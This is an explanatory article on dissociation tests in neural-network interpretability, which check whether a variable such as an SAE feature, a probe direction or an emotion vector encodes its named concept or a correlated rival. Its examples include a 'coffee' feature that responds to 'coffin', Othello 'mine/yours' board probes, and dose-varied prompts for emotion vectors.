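# Dissociation tests for whether a neural network's internal variable encodes a named concept

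## What does it mean to say that an internal variable encodes a concept?

A dissociation test is an experiment that checks whether a quantity inside a trained neural network tracks the concept researchers have named it after, or something else that usually accompanies that concept. Such tests belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Researchers often report that a network has a neuron for some subject, a direction for truth or a feature for deception. Developers hope to use such findings to monitor and correct models, which only works if the names are right. For example, a "deception" monitor that in fact tracks theatrical vocabulary would miss a plainly worded lie.

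### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Most of the networks in this literature are language models called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries.

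Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, a process that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}) + \text{FFN}\big(x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

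where $x^{l}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, which makes it a natural place to look for a concept. They often take their readings at the last token of a prompt because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the model computes its next token from the final vector at that position.

### Neurons, directions and features

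An internal variable is any quantity that a researcher reads from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a neuron, a single number inside the feed-forward network. Neurons are easy to find, but many are hard to name because they respond to unrelated things. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and keeping those directions nearly perpendicular.

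If that is right, a direction is better to study than a neuron. A direction is a vector $w$ with as many entries as the activation vector $x$, and the variable is the position of $x$ along it, which is the dot product $w \cdot x$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts in roughly this way. Researchers have used directions to track traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, according to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026). The hypothesis may well hold for only some concepts. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a straight line is a poor approximation to many of the behaviours that people try to control with one.

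The remaining kind of variable comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. From each vector $x$ it computes a list of feature activations $a_1, a_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector, up to a constant, as $\hat{x} = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots$, where each $f_j$ is a direction. Training minimises

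$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild $x$ accurately while keeping few features active. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as $x$ has entries, according to Zhang and colleagues. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. An SAE feature starts life as a number in a list, and somebody has to name it afterwards.

A variable's label is the name of the concept it is said to encode. To label neurons and SAE features, researchers usually begin with top-activating examples, the texts on which the variable takes its highest values. There can be millions of features, too many for people to review, so a second language model writes a short description of each from its examples. Researchers usually check a description by having a language model use it to predict the variable's activation on other texts, then scoring it by the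 correlation between predicted and actual values (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). Two descriptions that fit the sampled texts equally well will score about the same, however different their meanings. Räz makes a similar point about images. When a person sees a plane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Researchers normally choose a concept before looking for the direction that encodes it. They collect texts to which the concept applies and texts to which it does not, then train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict from the network's activations whether the concept applies. The probe's weights give the direction, and its accuracy on texts held back from training measures the concept's decodability. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which answer, so researchers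 run control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they assign random labels to words and measure how well the probe predicts them.

An even simpler method, which needs no classifier, is to average the activations for each set of texts and subtract one average from the other. Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the concept is "harmful request". Three harmful requests produce the activations (4, 3), (6, 2) and (5, 4), and three harmless ones produce (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (5, 3) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (4, 2). A new text with activation $(x, y)$ gets the score $4x + 2y$. The harmful requests score 22, 28 and 28, and the harmless ones score 6, 8 and 4. The point halfway between the means, (3, 2), scores 16, which can serve as the threshold.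 A text at (4, 1) scores 18, so it counts as harmful.

The researcher overlooked that all three harmful requests were questions and all three harmless ones were commands. In this network the first entry follows question form (about 5 for a question, 1 for a command), and only the second follows harm (about 3 for a harmful request, 1 for a harmless one). A harmless question therefore lands near (5, 1) and scores 22, while a harmful command lands near (1, 3) and scores 10. The direction misclassifies both, although it separated the original six texts perfectly. Subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, and the largest difference affects the direction most, whether or not the researcher meant to measure it. Question form is a rival property here, which is a property other than the named concept that could explain the variable's behaviour.

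Researchers can change a variable as well as read it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Ablation removes a variable's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention, which many papers call patching, replaces a variable's value on one input with its value on another.

### Information, use and the right label

Saying that a variable "encodes" a concept can mean at least three things. The information claim is that knowing the variable's value reduces uncertainty about whether the concept applies. The use claim is that the network uses this information to produce its output. The label claim is that the variable stands for this concept rather than for something correlated with it.

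*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that distinguishes carrying information about a property, using that information, and standing for the property. A person looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one while experimenters record brain activity. One area responds more strongly to ripe apples. Its activity might merely spill over from a neighbouring area and play no part in the decision, in which case the area carries information about ripeness that the brain doesn't use to decide. Or the decision might depend on the area, but the area might respond to redness. If the experimenters show only a variety whose red apples are ripe and whose green ones are not, the area carries information about ripeness and helps to guide the choice, but it stands for colour.

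Pohl and colleagues put this in terms of information theory. Write $s$ for ripeness, $r$ for the response and $n$ for colour. The entropy $H(s)$ measures the uncertainty about ripeness, and the mutual information $I(s;r)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the response removes. The ratio $I(s;r)/H(s)$, which they call sensitivity, runs from 0 to 1, and a colour area can score high on it. The telling quantity is the same ratio with colour held fixed,

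$$\frac{I(s;r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}$$

which falls to 0 for a pure colour area, because among green apples alone its response gives no clue to ripeness. But the experimenters need the right apples to find this out. In a variety where colour settles ripeness completely, $H(s \mid n)$ is itself zero and the ratio has no value. More apples of that variety would not help. They need some that are green and ripe.

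Much of the older argument about representation concerns the difference between carrying information and being used. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also bear on the system's goals, be in a format the system could use, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but that information becomes easy to read out only after much further processing. At Level 3, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

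Each level suits a different kind of research, so Baker and colleagues do not rank them. They place linear decoding at Level 2. A successful probe shows that information is present in a convenient format, but not whether the network uses it.

Networks sometimes make little use of a variable that a probe can decode. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model has to close each bracket with the right partner. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Removing the depth directions on those versions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs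 by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. However, the models were very small, and other interventions in the study suggested that the attention mechanism does use the depth and distance directions to work out where to look. The removal result therefore means only that the model can do without those directions in the residual stream.

Language models give similar results. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had picked the wrong candidate as its answer. A probe on the last layer still recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%. The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.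 A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use the activations being probed.

Even proof that a network uses a variable would not settle which concept the variable encodes. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and controls the frog's strike at prey. Its causal role has been clear for decades, but researchers still disagree about what it represents.

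Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines representation by both information and use. Part of a model represents a learned concept if it is active on instances of the concept (coactivation) and removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it makes the network fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben uses these conditions to criticise a well-known project that matched units in image classifiers to concepts. Even in the best examples, units overlapped by at most 30% with the image regions that people had marked for the concept, and removing units reduced performance on the class concerned by about 8% on average.

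The definition is strict about whether a variable is used but looser about which concept it is said to encode. As worded, coactivation requires the variable to be active when the concept is present, but not inactive when the concept is absent. In a different context, Freiesleben notes the danger that if basketballs are the only orange things in a dataset, a "basketball" vector may really be a vector for orange. Harding requires information and use, and adds that a variable must be able to misrepresent, meaning that it can stand for a concept and still have the wrong value. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares Harding's criteria with Yetman's own.

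Ronge and colleagues found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that carries information about its named concept and affects the output, but still has the wrong label. It is an SAE feature in layer 29, automatically labeled "references to coffee". The feature is active on "coffee", but it responds to the token "coff" in any word, including "coffin". The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model went on to write about a coffin. When they steered the feature strongly downward, the model stayed on topic but avoided the word "coffin", using others such as "casket". A single prompt is weak evidence about everything the feature does, but this result is hard to reconcile with a feature for coffee.

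Another feature, in layer 18, is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It also responded to a German and a Japanese passage about coffee, neither of which contains the letters "coff", so spelling cannot fully explain its responses. The two labels alone give no reason to trust one more than the other. Ordinary English writing about coffee would not help much either, because mentions of the drink and the letters "coff" appear together. A word like "coffin" or "Kaffee" separates them, and dissociation tests, which mainly test the label claim, depend on finding such cases.

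## What is a dissociation test, and why can one case count against a label?

A dissociation test compares two labels that fit a variable's known behaviour about equally well, using a case for which they predict different results. For the layer-29 "coffee" feature that Ronge and colleagues studied, a sentence about a coffin is such a case. The coffee label predicts a low value, but the value was high, which is what a spelling label (the letters "coff") predicts.

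### The argument and its hidden premises

The argument against the coffee label runs as follows.

1. If the feature encodes coffee, it is inactive on text that has nothing to do with coffee.
2. A sentence about lowering a coffin has nothing to do with coffee.
3. The feature is active on that sentence.
4. Therefore the feature does not encode coffee.

Other dissociation tests use the same argument. If a variable encodes a concept $C$, it should follow $C$ in the case being tested. In that case $C$ is present (or absent), but the variable does not follow it, so the variable does not encode $C$. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

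Premise 1 is the weak point, because a variable that encodes coffee will be inactive on the coffin sentence only if four other things are true.

A case counts against a label only if the researcher has classified the case correctly. Otherwise, the variable may still encode the named concept. A text about a coffin is clearly not about coffee, but a text about chicory or caffeine tablets is harder to classify, and people disagree far more about which requests are harmful or which statements are deceptive.

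The network must also have detected whether $C$ applies. This matters most when the variable is inactive. Suppose the coffee feature is zero on a Finnish sentence about coffee (*kahvi*). If the model has learned hardly any Finnish, nothing inside it could respond to the word's meaning, so the zero is no evidence against the label. Asking the model to translate the sentence would be a sensible check.

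The measurement also has to work. A researcher may read the variable at the wrong token, or at a layer where the network hasn't finished computing it. A probe may also compute something that the network doesn't. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts moves in a board game. The network might store only a list of the moves so far, and a powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the position from that list. The probe's output would then track the board even though no variable in the network did.

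Finally, the network must not have made an error. A variable can stand for coffee and still have the wrong value, just as a faulty thermometer's reading stands for temperature even when it is wrong.

Write $E$ for "the variable encodes $C$", $A_1$ to $A_4$ for the four assumptions, and $F$ for "the variable follows $C$ in this case". The first premise is really

$$(E \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4) \rightarrow F$$

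where $\wedge$ means "and". If $F$ turns out false, at least one of the five statements on the left is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. The researcher has to make the four assumptions secure before blaming $E$.

In the coffin case they are fairly secure. The classification is beyond dispute, and the steered model's switch to "casket" suggests that it had not confused the object with a drink. The spelling label also predicts that the feature will respond when "coff" appears in other words, which a chance misfire would not explain. A case like this clearly should lower confidence in a label, though by how much depends on how probable the result is under each label.

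### Where two labels disagree

Any two yes-or-no labels divide texts into four groups. For the coffee feature, the groups look like this.

| | Contains "coff" | Does not contain "coff" |
|---|---|---|
| About coffee | "She ordered a coffee." Both labels predict a high value. | "Sie bestellte einen Kaffee." Coffee predicts high, spelling predicts low. |
| Not about coffee | "They lowered the coffin." Coffee predicts low, spelling predicts high. | "They closed the gate." Both labels predict a low value. |

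The labels make the same prediction in the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so no number of texts from those cells can decide between them. The other two cells contain the conflict cases. If a researcher collects texts about coffee and texts about other things, nearly all of them will fall on the diagonal, because texts about the drink usually contain the word.

The choice is harder when a variable responds to both properties. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a small example. Let $C$ and $R$ be 1 or 0 according to whether the concept and the rival property are present, and compare the scores

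$$s_1 = C \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2 = C + \alpha R, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, $s_2$ is 1.6 when both properties are present, 1 for the concept alone, 0.6 for the rival alone and 0 for neither. Every text with the concept still scores higher than every text without it, so the AUROC (the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one) is 1 for $s_2$, as it is for $s_1$.

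Ranking the conflict cases also wouldn't reveal that $s_2$ partly tracks spelling, because the Kaffee sentence still scores higher than the coffin sentence, 1 to 0.6. The researcher has to hold the concept fixed and compare texts with and without the rival, which reveals a difference of 0.6. Conflict cases can also mislead a researcher who doesn't check the diagonal. Klein points out that a score of $-R$, which has nothing to do with the concept, ranks them perfectly because it gives 0 to the Kaffee sentence and $-1$ to the coffin sentence. So the conflict cases can distinguish a pure coffee feature from a pure spelling feature, but a researcher needs all four cells to detect a mixture.

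### Black discs and my discs

Othello provides an unusually exact case. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and the network learned to predict the next square. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

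Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, but probes with one extra, nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%. They also altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a changed disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They concluded that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, and that the representation is nonlinear.

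The last part of that conclusion depended on the labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and a legal move for black becomes a legal move for white if every disc changes colour. The prediction therefore depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda proposed that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" from that player's point of view.

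| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | yours |
| White disc | yours | mine |

"Black" and "mine" apply to the same discs on black's turns but to opposite discs on white's turns, so every white turn is a conflict case. A black disc that nobody traps for ten turns stays black throughout but alternates between "mine" and "yours".

Nanda trained one colour probe on black's turns and another on white's. Each was almost perfect on its own player's turns. The two probes' directions were nearly the negatives of each other, and each probe worked fairly well on the other player's turns once Nanda reversed its output. A researcher who looked only at black's turns would have reported an excellent "black" direction and seen no sign of a problem.

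The same flip explains why the linear colour probes failed. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. A linear probe computes a score $am + bt + k$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A black disc has $(m,t) = (1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. These two scores add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be positive. A white disc has $(m,t) = (-1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. These scores also add up to $2k$, so $k$ must be negative, and no choice of weights can meet both conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two quantities to get the colour, $m \times t$, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do so.

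Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more systematically. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, close to the roughly 73% that a probe would score over a whole game if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figure, 99.5%, for the mine/yours labels.

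Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. Errors against the altered board fell from 2.72 per position to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 they recorded for the more elaborate nonlinear method. Some attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) attended only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves each turn, as computing "mine" and "yours" would require.

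This result counts against "black" as the label for a direction. The network still has information about colour, since a nonlinear probe can recover it. Li and colleagues were right that the network tracks the board and uses what it tracks, but they had looked for the categories a human spectator would use. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting such preconceptions onto a network, and add that there may not always be one natural description. For example, suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call it a nonlinear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of distance squared.

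### Four ways to come apart

Researchers can find a mismatch between a variable and its concept by observation or by intervention. In the simplest mismatch, the variable is active when the concept is absent, like the coffee feature on "coffin". In the opposite mismatch, the variable is inactive when the concept is present. The "black" direction shows both on white's turns, with high values for white discs and low values for black ones. An unexpected high value is usually easier to interpret than an unexpected low one, which might only mean that the network did not detect the concept in that case.

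Another kind of mismatch occurs when behaviour that should depend on the concept changes but the variable doesn't. For example, a model might refuse a request after a small edit makes it harmful, while the value of its "harm" direction stays the same. Either the direction doesn't encode harm or the model refused by a route that doesn't use it. In the second half of Othello games, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and the board probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. Yet changing the board directions late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors per position instead of 1.99. The network apparently has a shortcut for nearly full boards but also uses its representation of the board. This kind of mismatch is therefore weak evidence against a label until the researcher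 has ruled out a second route.

Finally, a researcher may change the variable and get the wrong behaviour. Lowering a feature labelled "coffee" should make a model avoid coffee. If the model avoids the word "coffin" instead, the change in behaviour matches the rival label.

An intervention that has no effect counts against the claim that the model uses the variable, but it doesn't always test the variable's label. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes directions that predict whether a model will capitulate, or abandon its answer. In one small model, the direction predicted this significantly better than chance, with a probe score of 0.632, but ablating it did not change the model's behaviour at all. Ablating a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. The null result for the weaker direction leaves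 open what that direction stands for, because no rival label predicted the outcome.

### Single and double dissociation in the brain

The word "dissociation" comes to interpretability from neuropsychology, where it describes a patient losing one ability but keeping another. Hans-Lukas Teuber illustrated the logic in 1955 with damage to the temporal lobes, which impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch. This single dissociation suggests that the temporal lobes are specific to vision, but Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that it might only mean the visual task is more vulnerable to damage there.

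Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which one patient does badly on the visual task and normally on the touch task, and another, with damage elsewhere, has the reverse pattern. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't easily explain both results. The patients HM and KF are a famous pair from memory research. After surgery, HM could hold a few digits in mind but could not form new long-term memories. KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists had assumed that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, and KF's case made that assumption hard to maintain.

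The inference can fail even with two patients. Suppose a single mechanism performs both tasks, and mild damage leaves patient A with scores of 90 on Task I and 60 on Task II, while severe damage leaves patient B with 10 and 30. Each patient is better at a different task, although they differ only in the amount of damage. Tim Shallice's solution, which Davies sets out, is to compare the patients with each other on each task. A must score higher than B on one task and lower than B on the other.

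Computer models showed that a double dissociation can arise in a system without separate components. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a neural network that pronounced words via their meanings and had no separable components. Damage to it could still produce a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract ones. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism and argued that they were the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times, a few results will show much more harm to one ability, and a few will show much more harm to the other. These extreme results resemble the striking patient cases.

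Even a perfect double dissociation may have a small cause. In *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, but this does not show that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

Before *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), Dunn and Kirsner had proposed a stricter criterion, the reversed association. It requires scores on two tasks to rise together across one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions across another. If both scores depend on a single process, and each always rises or always falls as that process improves, then the scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association therefore rules out a single process of that kind.

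A dissociation doesn't prove that two independent processes exist. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, give a counterexample in which one process has efficiency $p_1$ and the other has efficiency $p_2 = -p_1^2$, so the first completely determines the second. The score on one task is their sum, $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. It can therefore move with or against the score on another task that rises steadily with $p_1$.

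Davies reasonably concludes that a double dissociation doesn't prove a theory. It supports the theory to the extent that the theory explains it better than competing theories do. Chater adds that a single dissociation can be strong evidence when whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Both points also apply to labels. A conflict case is useful because one label predicts the result and the other doesn't, even if there is no mirror-image case.

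Neuropsychologists, however, compare performance on two tasks to learn whether the tasks depend on separate mechanisms, while a dissociation test compares two labels for one variable. A feature that is active on "coffin" and inactive on "Kaffee" has failed as a coffee feature in both conflict cells, but this doesn't show whether the model has separate mechanisms for spelling and meaning. To study that, a researcher would damage different parts of the model and compare the effects. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, using a test battery for aphasia (language loss after brain damage). Damage to attention and to feed-forward networks produced different symptom profiles, but the symptoms combined very differently from those of human patients.

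### Discriminant validity

A closer analogy is discriminant validity in psychological testing, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described in 1959. A depression questionnaire should measure depression and not anxiety, even though many people have both. One way to check this, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), is to compare how well the test predicts different outcomes. A depression questionnaire fails this check if it predicts the outcomes of anxiety as well as it predicts those of depression.

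The depression questionnaire's scores may correlate with anxiety because depression itself does. Klein requires that a score not depend on the other property once the target is held fixed. For example, among equally depressed people, the more anxious ones should not score higher. Pohl and colleagues follow similar reasoning when they measure ripeness with colour held fixed.

Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) presents a similar grid for language models, with each probe tested on every concept. The probes were accurate on their own concepts and no better than chance on unrelated ones, as they should be. Such a grid can expose confusion only between the concepts it includes.

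Klein applied the requirement to probes that were about equally accurate. In one experiment, the probes used a model's activations to predict whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. The rival property was a positive opinion of the food, which matched the opinion of the service in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then used pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, this edit moved the "service" score by between 54% and 83% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. These probes still predicted service very well, with an AUROC of about 0.97 for the best, so their accuracy did not reveal that the opinion of the food affected their scores.

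Probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' were also sensitive to gender. Changing only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the professions, depending on the probe, although the probes were again about equally accurate. Across the experiments, more accurate probes were sometimes more sensitive to the rival and sometimes less. When Klein trained probes on data in which the rival was equally common with and without the target, most of the systematic shift disappeared, but some remained for the restaurant reviews.

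Unlike the Othello result, these results are a matter of degree. If a score moves 60% of the way when only the food changes, neither label fits it exactly, and "service" is a poor name for it even if it ranks most reviews correctly. Klein also tested only rival labels he had named in advance, so a probe that passed could still depend on a property nobody thought to vary.

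## How are inputs built that pull a variable apart from its concept?

Natural text seldom contains the conflict cases that a dissociation test needs, so researchers usually write them. The easiest cases to write change a sentence's meaning while keeping its wording almost the same. Changing only the rival property is harder, because the edit must leave the concept unchanged. Testing against a rival that nobody has identified yet is hardest, because researchers have to search for it.

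### Same words, different dose

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took the first approach with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had built directions named after emotions and wanted to know whether these followed a prompt's meaning or its vocabulary.

To make the directions, they started from 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the residual stream on these stories and averaged it over every token from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average across all the emotions, the emotion vector is

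$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \bar{x}.$$

The subtraction removed whatever the stories had in common, such as the story format, but some influences unrelated to emotion remained. The researchers therefore collected activations on neutral dialogues, found the directions of greatest variation that together accounted for half of the variance, and removed those directions from every vector. Their main findings also held without this step.

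A "desperate" vector might respond only to the word "desperate" and its synonyms rather than to the concept, so the instructions for the stories forbade those words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows that such a ban is not enough. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words it tends to appear near. He represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order and without running a language model on the story. The original stories were not public, so he used stories about 12 emotions that an independent replication had generated from the same instructions.

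These averages separated each emotion from the other 11 with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Even the vectors for the 12 emotion words, used without any training stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife shows why. It never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that often appear near it.

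Barenholtz also reanalysed a "pain" direction that Tagliabue and colleagues had found in 25 open models. They had made it by subtracting the average of a set of control sentences, some of which described frightening situations. The cosine between this direction and the fear direction was only 0.12, where 1 means that the two point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. With a neutral baseline instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Subtracting a rival concept pushes a direction away from that concept, so a low cosine may partly result from the choice of control sentences.

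Other evidence about the emotion vectors can't separate meaning from vocabulary either. Their main axis of variation correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is at 0.81, and a second axis correlates with ratings of intensity at 0.66, but Sofroniew and colleagues expected that simple word vectors might give similar results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the pleasantness axis in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The intensity axis was less stable. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 when the model Gemma had written the stories, but no more than 0.17 when the model Apertus had. Emotion vectors therefore seem to depend partly on which model wrote the stories.

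Researchers can also list the output tokens that a vector makes more likely. For Claude's "guilty" vector, the list begins with "guilt", "conscience" and "guilty". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a noisier list for a Gemma model, with word fragments, emoji and words from several languages. Researchers can't tell from a list like Claude's whether the vector encodes the concept of guilt or only its vocabulary, because either kind of vector would produce such a list.

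Sofroniew and colleagues wrote templates in which changing a number changes the emotional meaning while the words stay the same. One was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. They measured activations along the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply, and found that the activations varied with the dose.

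In a similar prompt, a cheerful user reports having taken either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by a single digit, but the larger dose is life-threatening. At that digit, the early layers showed no systematic difference between the versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg, and the difference was largest at the colon before the reply.

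A vocabulary label does not predict this, because both prompts contain the same happy words apart from the number. An average of static word vectors would differ between the two prompts only by the number's own vector, which is the same whatever the number counts. Barenholtz therefore accepts that his method can't test these templates, and he lists them among the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

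However, a variable that simply rose with larger numbers would pass if the dose template were the only one. It would fail on a second template in which a larger number is better news, such as how many months somebody's savings will last. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from their set of templates that the vectors follow neither surface wording nor numerical patterns. Danger is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a higher dose makes the situation both more dangerous and more frightening. Separating danger from fear would take an input such as a character who is terrified of a harmless spider.

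Another design compares identical words in different contexts. In one prompt, a user has had a hard time in their marriage lately, and in the other, a good time. Both prompts then describe an anniversary party in the same words. On those shared words, the activation of the "happy" vector differed little between the prompts in the early layers but substantially in the late layers. That difference must come from the earlier context. But "hard" and "good" are emotional words themselves, so the dose prompts are the cleaner test.

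The researchers also tested whose emotion the vectors track. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differ from those expected in the reply. In one, the user has just put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's advice. Readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). The colon reading predicted the reply's emotional content much better than the earlier reading did (0.87 compared with 0.59), so "the user's emotion" would be the wrong label for the colon reading.

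The researchers also looked for a lasting mood. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents to which it gave the highest scores had little emotional content, so the researchers declined to call it a variable for lasting mood. This was sensible, because a classifier can do well on held-out examples from the same source as its training data by using the habits of whoever wrote them.

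Sofroniew and colleagues interpret an emotion vector fairly narrowly, as encoding the emotion concept that matters for the current stretch of text and for what comes next, whichever character it belongs to. They do not claim that it encodes any character's persistent state or that the model feels anything, and they say the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories. The dose prompts are good evidence against a purely verbal explanation of the vectors that responded to them, but they don't establish that all 171 names are correct.

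### Edits that change only the rival

The dose prompts change the concept and keep the rival fixed. Klein did the reverse. Of his two toy scores, $C$ and $C + \alpha R$, only the second changes when an edit alters the rival $R$ and leaves the concept $C$ alone. He measured that change as a fraction of the change that the concept itself makes:

$$\mathrm{CF}_R = \frac{\text{average of } \pm\,[\,s(x') - s(x)\,]}{\bar{s}_{C=1} - \bar{s}_{C=0}}$$

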